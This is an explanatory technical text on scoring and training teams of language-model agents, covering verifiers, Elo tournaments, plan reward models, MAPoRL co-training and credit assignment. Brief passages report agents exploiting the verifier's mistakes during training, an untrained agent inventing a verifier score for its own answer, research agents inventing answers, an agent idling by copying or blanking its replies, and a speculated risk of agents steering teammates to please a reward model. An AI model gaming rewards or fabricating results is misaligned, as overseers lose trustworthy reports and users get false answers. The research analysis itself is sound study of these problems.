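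In one example, five verifiers read a wrong solution to a maths problem. Three found the mistake and two approved the solution. One of the two had answered without working through the steps. The other had been told to check unit conversions, and it found nothing wrong because the problem had no units to convert. Its approval was reasonable for that one aspect but did not show whether the answer was right.

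The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 300 competition maths problems. The last three columns each show results from choosing among 16 outputs.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Most common answer | Reward model's choice | Aspect verifiers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 52.7 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 64.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
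| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 |

Choosing the most common answer, choosing with a reward model and choosing with aspect verifiers all beat a single answer, but the aspect verifiers came first only for the two Gemini models. The full experiment covered eight models and four subjects: maths, general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming. The aspect verifiers beat the most common answer in 25 of the 32 comparisons. They beat the reward model, which was then the best open reward model of its size on RewardBench, in 21 comparisons and tied with it in five.

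Mostly weaker models benefited. With GPT-4o, the most common answer was at least as good as the verifiers' choice in all four subjects. On programming, the verifiers' choice was correct 92% of the time, compared with 94% for a single answer. The science and programming tests had only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points on them could be due to chance.

In seven of eight comparisons, a varied group of verifiers did better than the single best verifier asked the same number of times. In the eighth, which tested Gemini-1.5-Pro on science questions, asking the best verifier repeatedly did better by six points.

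With 256 outputs from Gemini-1.5-Flash, the aspect verifiers reached 69% on the maths problems, while the other two methods levelled off at around 61%. But each verifier has to be called separately for every output, so 16 outputs and 10 verifiers would take 16 calls to write the answers and 160 to check them. When the total number of calls was small, the simpler methods did better because they could use more of the calls to write answers.

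Lifshitz and colleagues evaluated everything using answer keys and programming tests, so their results are about correctness. They did not test whether a group of aspect verifiers would pick the report people found clearest. Companies have since replaced the models in the experiment, and the pattern with GPT-4o suggests the gains could be smaller for stronger models.

### Tournaments of ideas

A new scientific hypothesis can't be checked against a known answer, so some systems compare hypotheses in pairs and rank them through a tournament. The best-known example is Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents built on Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) first described the system in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in May 2026.

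A scientist writes a research goal. A Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. A Reflection agent then reviews the hypotheses for errors and novelty. It needs web search to do this well. When the researchers gave it ideas from published papers, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

A Ranking agent runs the tournament by comparing hypotheses in pairs and deciding which is better. It simulates a scientific debate of several turns to compare the leading hypotheses, and compares the rest more quickly. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new or highly ranked ones.

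An Evolution agent then revises or combines the top-ranked ideas. The new versions join the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The agents can therefore respond to the judge's verdicts without changes to their weights.

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between A and B, the formula on the left gives A's expected score, and after it the formula on the right updates A's rating:

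$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} \qquad\qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose A is rated 1200 and B 1400. The 200-point gap gives A an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. With K at 32, a common value in chess, A would gain 24 points for winning and lose 8 for losing. If A won, the ratings would be 1224 and 1376, and A's expected score in a rematch would rise to 0.29.

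Elo uses the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with 200 Elo points equal to a difference of 1.15 between two reward model scores. A reward model can score a text it has never seen, but a hypothesis gets an Elo rating only through matches. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so a rating shows how a hypothesis compares with its rivals, and one rated 1400 could be the best of a bad group.

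### Whether a higher Elo rating means a better hypothesis

Gottweis and colleagues first checked the ratings against an answer key. They gave the system difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA diamond test, treating each question as a research goal. They sorted the answers into bands of 50 Elo points and found that answers in higher bands were more often correct. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much the ranking helped, because that depends on how often the system's other answers were correct.

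Combining answers from different questions could also be misleading, since some questions are much easier than others. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times to measure the question's difficulty. They also looked at rankings within each question and again found that higher-ranked answers were more accurate on average.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, simulated debate was no better than a simple comparison on 2,000 general matches, but it was better on matches between highly rated answers. With the newer 2.5 Flash, debate was better on both kinds of match. Simple comparisons with 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever answer came second, and debate almost eliminated this bias.

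The evidence from human experts is weaker. Biomedical researchers who had written 11 of the research goals ranked the outputs of four AI systems without knowing which system produced each one. The co-scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance would usually produce a difference at least this large. The experts also gave the co-scientist the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

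Gottweis and colleagues observe that the experts' preferences seem to match the Elo ratings. However, this comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show that a scientist would prefer a hypothesis rated 1500 to one rated 1300 for the same goal. Four language model judges also preferred the co-scientist, but two of them were Gemini models, like the co-scientist's agents.

Two other results rely on the ratings. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. On 15 goals, the system's hypotheses eventually rated higher than the experts' best guesses. But the Evolution agent starts from past winners, and the Meta-review agent passes on the judge's recurring criticisms. Later hypotheses would therefore probably win more matches even if scientists didn't think they were better.

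In a larger human study, nine cancer and blood specialists in two groups rated 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Their ratings were mostly favourable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.745 between the two groups. But a clinician had already removed the implausible proposals, so the study is better evidence about the quality of the remaining ones than about the tournament's ranking.

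Laboratory tests provide the best evidence that the system can find useful ideas. Specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. In a separate search for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, one of three worked against several types of leukaemia cell. For liver fibrosis, drugs aimed at two of the system's three proposed targets worked in miniature lab-grown livers. In each case, people chose from the highest-ranked ideas and nobody tested a comparable group of low-ranked ones, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the Elo ratings rather than the experts' choices.

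*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a later system for biological research, relies less on its ratings, using them only to decide which hypotheses to test first. A language model compares hypotheses in pairs, and the four with the highest Elo ratings in each round are tested against patient data. These tests show whether the predicted effect exists, and the paper separately reports cases where the effect is the opposite of the one predicted.

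### Scoring a plan before the agents start

Best-of-n selection takes a lot of compute when each output needs a whole team of agents. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, so choosing the best of eight runs would use about 120 times as many. Developers could save most of this compute by scoring several of the orchestrator's plans, which set out how to split the task and which agent does each part, and running only the best one.

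The usual way to judge a plan is to carry it out. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) trains an orchestrator this way. The orchestrator writes several plans for each question, the sub-agents carry them out, and each plan earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

A single run is also an unreliable test of a plan, because a good plan can fail when the coder makes a typing error. Suppose plan A leads to the right answer 60% of the time and plan B 40%. If each runs once, only A succeeds in 36% of cases and only B in 16%, so when the results differ, the worse plan comes out ahead 31% of the time.

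*Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model, OrchRM, to score the plan itself. OrchRM's training method first collects runs in which agents have carried out different plans. It then uses the intermediate artifacts from those runs, the material agents produce on the way to a final answer, to form pairs of winning and losing plans without human labels.

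In the rent team, for example, one plan might assign an agent to collect data for every district, while another leaves this to the coder. The first could produce a complete data file and the second a file with gaps. A method that evaluates the files could rank the first plan higher even if both reports happened to give the right median rent.

The second step is to train the reward model on these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for pairs of drafts. Training raises the winning plan's score relative to the losing plan's. No person chose the winners, so the score predicts which plan will work better rather than which one a human manager would prefer.

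Once trained, OrchRM can score a new plan before any sub-agent starts work. The orchestrator writes eight plans, OrchRM scores them, and the team carries out the one with the highest score. If a plan takes 1,000 tokens to write and 50,000 to carry out, this would use 58,000 tokens, plus a little for the scoring, compared with 408,000 to write and carry out all eight. Developers can also use the scores to train the orchestrator without running the sub-agents for every plan it tries.

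Tsang and colleagues report that OrchRM reduced the tokens needed for training by a factor of up to 10 and raised accuracy by up to 8% when they used it to select among plans at answer time. They compared it with existing methods that run the sub-agents to judge a plan. The tasks were maths problems, questions that require web searches and questions that combine several facts, so the accuracy gains show that more answers were correct, but not whether people would consider the plans sensible.

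A plan's value also depends on the agents that carry it out. If developers replaced the coder with a much stronger model, the best plan might have fewer and larger parts, but a reward model trained on the old team could still give higher scores to plans with many small ones. Developers would then need to retrain it on runs from the new team.

*OrchBench* (2026) tests plans with a simulation, which needs neither a learned evaluator nor working sub-agents. Each task has limits on time and tokens and is already divided into subtasks. A label shows how much worse each subtask goes when agents shorten the information it needs. The planner decides which agent does what and what information they pass on. Because the simulation is deterministic, the same plan always gets the same result. But the subtasks are fixed, so *OrchBench* can't test whether the planner would have split the task well.

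### A rubric judge in a working research team

Anthropic's research system had a similar problem assigning work, which its engineers solved with written instructions. Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Its assignments could also be vague. In one case, a sub-agent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. The engineers told the lead agent to use one sub-agent for simple facts, two to four for direct comparisons and more than ten only for complex research. They also told it to give each sub-agent a clear objective and boundaries.

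The judge scored the team's finished answers, and the engineers improved the system mainly by rewriting prompts. They started with about 20 test queries, which was enough at first because one prompt change could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, or from six queries to sixteen. Twenty queries would be too few to detect later improvements of a few percentage points.

Anthropic is unusual among the developers in this section because it says it chose its judge partly for its agreement with people. Lifshitz and colleagues and Tsang and colleagues report only how often the chosen answers or plans led to correct results, while Gottweis and colleagues compared Elo ratings with an answer key and, more loosely, with experts' preferences between systems. But Anthropic gives no figures for the agreement, and it found the judge especially effective on questions with a clear answer, such as which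 three drug companies had the largest research budgets, where the judge could check whether the answer was right.

Human testers caught several problems that the automatic evaluation had missed. The agents favoured pages written to rank highly in search engines, invented answers to unusual queries, and sometimes failed because of faults in the system. Surprisingly, the evaluation missed the poor choice of sources even though the judge's rubric includes a criterion for using primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether the engineers added that criterion later or the judge failed to apply it. The engineers added advice on choosing sources to the agents' prompts, which helped, and they continued to test the system by hand.

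## Training agents together on a verifier's score

Choosing the best of several outputs doesn't change the agents, so a team that discusses badly will continue to do so. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *MAPoRL* by training the members of a debating team together. The reward came from a verifier that estimated whether each answer was correct. The verifier's labels came from answer keys, and no people rated the answers or the discussions.

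### The debate and its verifier

Each agent first answers the question alone. On every later turn, it reads all the answers so far, along with the verifier's score for each and a note that the scores are usually reliable but not perfect, and then writes a new answer. After the last turn, the most common answer becomes the final answer. The verifier's scores also serve as the training reward.

Park and colleagues built the verifier from a small language model with an extra layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1. For maths, they took 7,463 word problems from the GSM8K dataset, had the model write 100 solutions to each, and compared the final answers with the answer key. They kept 20 right and 20 wrong solutions per problem. If there weren't enough of one kind, they got more by prompting the model with a correct example or asking it to include a trivial mistake. The verifier then learned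 to predict, from any opening part of a solution, whether the final answer would be right. They built a second verifier for ANLI, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage. With 0.5 as the cutoff, the verifiers correctly classified 91% of GSM8K solutions and 92% of ANLI solutions.

In theory, this training makes the score equal the probability that a solution is correct, assuming that half the solutions to its problem are correct, as in the training data. Suppose the agents get a certain problem right 90% of the time, and one solution looks equally typical of correct and incorrect ones. Its true chance of being correct is 0.9, but the verifier will give it about 0.5. This error probably does little harm in training, which mostly depends on whether better solutions to the same problem get higher scores.

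Park and colleagues trained the agents on different questions from the verifier's to keep them from overfitting to it. For maths, the agents used 12,800 problems from TinyGSM, a synthetic extension of GSM8K, and for ANLI they used the 12,800 examples that followed the verifier's 10,000. A verifier trained on 40 labelled solutions to a problem may score new solutions by how closely they resemble those 40, and agents training on the same problem would learn to imitate them. New questions reduce this risk, but they don't remove mistakes that the verifier makes on every question. The agents learned to exploit some of these mistakes, and Park and colleagues had to add penalties to stop them.

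### Rewarding an answer for what follows it

An agent that cares only about its own current score has no reason to help the others. The influence-aware reward therefore also counts the scores of later answers:

$$R(q, s_{ta}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V(q, s_{ta}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(q, s_{t'j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s_{ta}$ is the answer that agent $a$ gives on turn $t$, and $V$ is the verifier's score. The index $t'$ runs over the $T$ turns, and $j$ runs over all $A$ agents, including $a$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. The denominator is the sum of the weights, which keeps the reward on the same scale as the scores. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the debate could continue.

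Suppose two agents debate for two turns with a discount of 0.5. One agent's first answer scores 0.3, and the second-turn answers score 0.9 and 0.7. The first answer earns

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.9 + 0.7}{2}}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{0.7}{1.5} \approx 0.47$$

A better first answer can earn a lower reward than a worse one if the second-turn answers that follow it score poorly. For example, a first answer that scored 0.5, followed by answers that scored 0.4 and 0.2, would receive a reward of 0.65/1.5, or 0.43. An agent can therefore increase its reward by giving a wrong solution that contains a useful first step.

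An agent can also gain reward without helping. If its partner's first answer scored 0.8, the partner receives 0.80, and both agents' rewards include the same amount for the second turn. The formula doesn't separate the answer that helped from the one that didn't, so dividing that credit requires other methods.

It is also unclear how far the published experiments test this formula, because the training settings give a discount of 1 for a simpler "cumulative" reward, which counts an agent's own later answers but not its partners'.

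Park and colleagues also tried extra incentives for revising well and persuading well. The agent receives a bonus after any of these changes from one turn to the next:

| Change | Situation before the change | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects its own wrong answer | Most agents were right | α₁ |
| The agent corrects its own wrong answer | Most agents were wrong | α₀ |
| The majority moves from wrong to right | The agent was right | β₁ |
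| The majority moves from wrong to right | The agent was wrong | β₀ |

The reverse changes receive equal penalties. The α₁ bonus rewards accepting good advice, the β₁ bonus rewards persuading others of a right answer, and the β₀ bonus rewards wrong answers that help others find the right one.

Only one incentive, α₁, had a clear effect. With α₁ set to 2, agents abandoned a correct majority answer in 2.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% without the bonus, but they did not correct more wrong answers. Park and colleagues report a small improvement from α₀, but it disappears when recalculated from their transition rates. When the majority was wrong, corrections exceeded new mistakes by 6.8 percentage points both with and without that bonus. The β incentives mostly changed the rates by less than one percentage point, and at least one of the published rates looks like a misprint.

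### Updating several agents at once

Park and colleagues trained the agents with multi-agent PPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation in which several policies learn at the same time. The agents in a team can share one frozen language model. Each agent has a small set of additional weights for each turn, less than 0.2% of the model's size, and training changes only these weights.

In each round of training, the agents first debate some questions. The verifier scores every answer, and the program calculates each answer's reward. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward from the question and the text so far. The advantage measures how much better or worse the result was than this prediction. If the value function predicted 0.40 and the answer earned 0.47, the advantage is about +0.07, and training makes the words in that answer more likely. Training makes them less likely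 when the advantage is negative.

PPO limits how far one round can move the agent. For each word fragment, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the fragment's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making a fragment more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. This matters because the program reuses each batch of debates four times.

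The usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model was very weak here, with a coefficient of only 0.0002.

All the agents update in the same round and then debate again. Park and colleagues call the method co-training because each agent trains with partners that are also changing.

### Why a fixed partner can discourage collaboration

Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue for co-training. On each turn, an agent either works alone, which earns a moderate reward, or collaborates by offering a partial idea, which earns less at first. If the agents collaborate enough, they solve the problem and each earns 1 per turn from then on.

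Suppose there are two turns, working alone earns 0.5 and collaborating earns 0.3. If both agents collaborate on the first turn, they solve the problem and earn 1 on the second. Otherwise, both do best to work alone on the second turn. An agent's total then depends on what the two do first:

| | Partner collaborates | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Agent works alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

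If the partner collaborates with probability π, collaborating earns 0.8 + 0.5π on average, which beats working alone only when π is above 0.4. An agent trained with a fixed partner that collaborates 20% of the time will therefore learn to work alone. Because the partner never learns, the agent cannot get it to collaborate more often.

When both agents learn, there are two stable outcomes: both collaborate or both work alone. If their choices include a little randomness that gradually fades, they settle on collaboration when

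$$R_{\text{syn}} > 3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$$

where $R_{\text{syn}}$ is the reward for a solved problem, $R_{\text{ind}}$ the reward for working alone and $R_{\text{col}}$ the initial reward for collaborating. This is equivalent to asking whether collaboration would be the better choice with a partner that decides by tossing a coin. Here the right-hand side is 0.9, so collaboration wins. If collaborating earned only 0.2 at first, the right-hand side would be 1.1 and both agents would settle on working alone, even though they would earn 1.2 each by collaborating and only 1.0 alone. Co-training may therefore need an extra incentive to collaborate. In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, two learning agents collaborated more on the first turn than one agent trained with a fixed partner.

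The argument applies only to frozen partners that collaborate too little. In the first example, an agent trained with a frozen partner that collaborated 70% of the time would learn to collaborate. The experiments on language models did not compare co-training with training one agent beside a frozen partner, so the study's case for co-training depends on the game.

### What the trained teams could do

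The language models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and the main experiments used Phi-3-mini. Park and colleagues trained two agents over three turns and then tested teams of three. Trained teams became more accurate from turn to turn, but untrained teams did not.

The agents also improved on a task they had not practised. The table shows the share of questions that teams of three answered correctly.

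| Practised on | Tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | GSM8K | Untrained | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.640 |
| ANLI | GSM8K | Trained | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
| – | ANLI | Untrained | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | Trained | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.507 |

The first turn is the same for both teams because the training covered only the later turns. On GSM8K, the trained team finished eight percentage points ahead of the untrained one. A little over half of that gap arose because the trained team improved during the discussion, and the rest because the untrained team got worse.

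When the trained agents answered without seeing any discussion, they did about as well as the original model. On GSM8K, the original model scored 0.609, and the agents trained for the second and third turns scored 0.604 and 0.611. This suggests that training improved their use of the discussion rather than their maths.

The trained agents may partly have learned to follow the verifier. Both the trained and untrained teams could see its scores, so an agent could improve by copying the highest-scoring answer. Park and colleagues don't compare the trained team with a program that returns the highest-scoring answer. But copying can't explain every success. In one published example, three trained agents gave different wrong answers to a problem about growing extra limbs, and the verifier scored them all below 0.2. On the next turn, all three gave the right answer. Untrained agents that started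 from the same wrong answers stayed wrong, and one made up a verifier score of 0.932 for its own solution.

Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with untrained agents and kept the 1,280 with a correct result and the highest verifier scores. Training the model to reproduce these debates (supervised fine-tuning) lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, to 0.578 on the second turn and 0.525 on the third. The researchers used a simple version of the method with few examples, and they note that other teams had more success by repeating the process and adding data.

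### Whether agents need to learn together

Later studies disagree about co-training. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) strongly supports it. In its experiments, a tool-using agent and a coding agent reached only 16% accuracy when they were trained separately and then combined, but 96% when they were trained together.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on maths and programming, using three model sizes and basing rewards only on whether the final answer was correct. They also trained one model to answer alone and then put copies of it in every role. In two kinds of team, one that voted on answers and one with an orchestrator and workers, these copies did at least as well as agents trained together.

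Only the third kind, in which an evaluator could send back a generator's work, beat the copies, and it did so only when the two roles had separate weights. The evaluator had learned to return unfinished attempts, and the generator to finish them on the next turn. With the larger models, this advantage mostly disappeared if a single model was allowed to write a longer answer.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested training with frozen partners. The researchers trained a small model to play games such as Werewolves, in which players have to work out who is secretly on the other side, and rewarded it for winning. One version controlled a single player beside frozen teammates, and another controlled the whole team. Both won about 80% of the games they had practised, but on new games the version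 with frozen teammates won 54.4% and the other won about 47%.

The 54.4% result on new games is uncertain because it came from the best point in one run, and a repeat of that run had fallen to 38.1% by the same stage of training. Still, the model clearly could learn to play in a team with frozen partners. This is consistent with the game in *MAPoRL*, because these partners had already learned from the moves of winning players and probably cooperated well enough to make teamwork worthwhile.

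Co-training seems most useful when the roles require different skills that a model would not learn by working alone, but the evidence comes from only a few tasks.

### Replacing the learned verifier

Several later systems also trained a team but changed the source of the score. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had the agents score each other. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws, and a third reads both and gives the solution a score of 1, 2 or 3. A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, a score of 1 does the opposite, and a score of 2 gives each 0.5. The critic therefore gains nothing by approving everything. Agents trained without these opposing rewards did worse than before training.

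The verifier's score is another agent's estimate of correctness. Xue and colleagues did not compare it with human ratings, but accuracy usually rose when measured against answer keys and programming tests. When they replaced the learned verifier in *MAPoRL* with a rule-based check, debating teams gained 0.8 percentage points on GSM8K and lost 1.4 on a harder set of maths problems.

*Co-RL* (2026) trains two models without a verifier or an answer key by using each model's answers as labels for the other. In tests with the same amount of training, this worked better than training each model on its own most common answers, perhaps because two different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

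Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, went back to the answer key but changed what it rewards. Three generators answer first, and critics then revise their answers. Apart from an adjustment for length, a critic's learning signal is

$$2 \times (\text{critic correct} - \text{share of generators correct})$$

where "critic correct" is 1 or 0. If only one generator in three was right, a right critic gets +1.33. If all three were right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for spoiling the answer. The whole system raised average accuracy from 39.9% to 41.9%. Critics trained without the subtraction reached 41.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

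*MRC-MMAgent*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), has an inspector that decides whether to accept an answer or continue searching. Correctness makes up 70% of the reward and valid formatting 10%. The remaining 20% depends on the inspector's decision. The team gets the full 20% for accepting a right answer or for continuing and correcting a wrong one, and half of it for continuing when the answer stays wrong. It gets none for accepting a wrong answer or for continuing when the answer was already right. This scheme resembles the revision incentives in *MAPoRL*, but the correctness labels come from comparing answers with a reference.

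### Scoring what a message tells the team

All these systems score answers or decisions about answers. A message can be valuable without containing an answer, for example when it supplies a missing fact, but few researchers have tried to reward such messages directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that explicit credit for single messages was the least developed part of the field.

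*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoSIR, a method that trains agents on a simple task where the value of a fact can be calculated exactly. Two to four agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total, but each agent sees only some of the ratings, so they have to share what they see and ask for what is missing.

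A Bayesian evaluator calculates what each agent should believe. It starts with every possible table that has a single best option and keeps those that match the ratings the agent has seen or heard. If option A is best in a quarter of the remaining tables, the probability that A is best is 1/4. The evaluator has no learned weights for the agents to exploit, although a language model helps extract the ratings from their messages.

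The team's surprisal measures how far the agents are from knowing the right option:

$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $K_i$ is the information agent $i$ has, $K$ is the information held by all of them, and $y^*$ is the option that is really best. An agent that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 contributes 2 bits, and one that gives it 1/2 contributes 1 bit. (The program treats probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to avoid infinite values.)

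A message is worth the amount by which it reduces the agents' total surprisal at the right option. Suppose the first agent reports a safety rating for option A, and two other agents each raise the probability they assign to the right option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each agent's surprisal falls by 1 bit, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating it would be worth nothing, because the others already know the rating.

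An agent is rewarded for sharing a rating only if the rating is true and the agent saw it or heard it from someone else. A lucky guess earns nothing, and an invented rating is penalised. A true rating isn't penalised for temporarily pointing towards the wrong option. Each statement also carries a small penalty to discourage repetition.

A question earns a reward based on how much a truthful answer would reduce the surprisal. In the same example, asking for the missing safety rating could also be worth 2 bits. Agents also write private answers during and after the discussion. An agent earns more for choosing an option that is probably best given what it knows, and for adding up the known ratings correctly. Without this reward, agents could learn to share information but not use it.

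Chen and colleagues used CoSIR to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven collaboration tasks. Average scores rose by 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points per task compared with the untrained models. CoSIR also beat the same models trained in the same environment with a reward based only on the team's final result, by 3.0 to 3.6 points. This is good evidence that rewarding useful messages helps, although the gains on single tasks were sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues did not test CoSIR against *MAPoRL*.

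On HiddenBench, where agents must combine private facts, the largest model's score rose from 64% to 75%, and the share of private facts its agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Across three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The agents repeated steps as often as before.

The method depends on knowing all the facts and the right answer. The team that writes reports on rents has no complete table of what a message might reveal, so its developers could not calculate the surprisal this way. They would have to hope that habits learned on the simple task carry over, as results on the seven tasks suggest.

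### If the score stood for preference

The scores in this section represent correctness, success in a game or useful information, and none of the researchers checked them against human preferences. An example from *MAPoRL* shows how much scores and preferences can differ. Two trained agents correctly worked out that a flag had eight rows of five stars. The verifier gave one solution 0.224 and the other 0.903, although the second contained a line of meaningless text and a reader would probably have preferred the first.

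Developers could put a preference reward model into the influence-aware formula without changing the training program much. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, but the program could use the predicted probability that a rater would prefer each draft to a standard one. The labels would be far more expensive. *MAPoRL* used about 300,000 solutions labelled with an answer key for its maths verifier. At two minutes each, people would need nearly 10,000 hours to judge that many.

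Some other parts would need replacing. Drafts of an introduction can't be put to a majority vote, and a revision may please one reader and annoy another, so training can't reward it for turning a wrong answer into a right one. CoSIR would have no single best option $y^*$. A message's value might instead be how much it raised the expected rating of the finished report, but somebody would first have to build an evaluator that predicts it.

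Rewarding agents for influencing their teammates would also be riskier with a preference score than with a correctness score, because an agent would gain by moving its teammates towards whatever the reward model scores highly instead of towards the right answer. If the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, an agent that gets its teammates to write more confidently would be rewarded for their reports as well as its own.

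Researchers would also find this harder to notice. Park and colleagues could check the trained team's answers against an answer key that did not depend on the verifier. Reports have no answer key, so developers would have to ask readers whether they preferred the trained team's reports.

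## Dividing credit among agents and their actions

A single score for a team's work doesn't measure how much each agent contributed. Suppose the rent team's reports usually score 0.5, and one scores 0.8 because the coder removed duplicate listings. Training then credits every agent with +0.3, including a reviewer that approved all five parts without reading them. If the next report scores 0.2 because the coder averaged the wrong column, the planner's sound plan gets the same −0.3 as the faulty script. Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each agent or action contributed. Many training methods skip it, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists several that give every agent the team's reward.

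### What a shared score teaches

Over many runs, some of this unfairness cancels out. If the reviewer's approval has no effect on the report, it will accompany good and bad reports about equally often, and the resulting updates will average out to zero. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a shared score moves each agent in the right direction on average. But each agent's updates are noisy because they also reflect the luck of all the others. For one role they measured, updates from a shared score were about 2.4 times as noisy as updates from an estimate of the agent's own contribution in a team of three agents, and 11 times as noisy in a team of nine.

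A shared score also doesn't discourage an agent from idling when the team scores just as well without its work, and other details of training can encourage idling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a method that trains one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. They measured a message's influence by hiding it from the model and checking how much the probabilities of the next message changed. After training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planning agent, and often copied the message it received or left its own blank. Accuracy on 500 maths problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after.

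The idleness also came from the way ReMA divides the training signal by the number of turns, which means each turn of a successful two-turn run is reinforced twice as strongly as each turn of a successful four-turn run. Blank replies tend to occur in shorter runs. Dividing by a smaller number also makes the penalty per turn larger when a short run fails, although Zhang and colleagues say the penalty is smaller. The bias towards short runs should therefore come mainly from successes. Removing the division reduced the idleness but did not end it.

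Ben-Gal and Tong show that rewarding only the agent whose work the team used trains agents to get chosen, even at the expense of the team's result. Suppose two coders both write correct scripts, and a selector uses the first coder's script 80% of the time. The first coder earns 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without it.

Researchers have tried two better methods. Counterfactual credit compares the team's score with the score it would have got if an agent had been absent or had acted differently. The other method has an evaluator read each action and score it directly.

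### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

An agent's leave-one-out credit is the team's score minus the team's score without that agent. For example, developers could run a planner and a coder in every combination on the same report, replacing an absent agent with a simple stand-in such as a fixed template.

| Agents at work | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Planner alone | 0.5 |
| Coder alone | 0.4 |
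| Both | 0.9 |

The planner's leave-one-out credit is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the coder's is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. These add up to 0.9, but the two agents raised the score by only 0.7 over the stand-ins. Together they add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate gains, and leave-one-out credits the full 0.2 to each agent.

Shapley credit, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953, avoids this double counting. Each agent's credit is the average amount the score rises when that agent joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

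| | Gain if first to join | Gain if second to join | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coder | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The credits now add up to 0.7. For $n$ agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(B_o \cup \{i\}) - v(B_o)\Big)$$

where $o$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, $B_o$ is the group of agents that join before agent $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score when only the agents in a group work. An agent that never changes the score gets zero, and one that usually lowers it gets negative credit.

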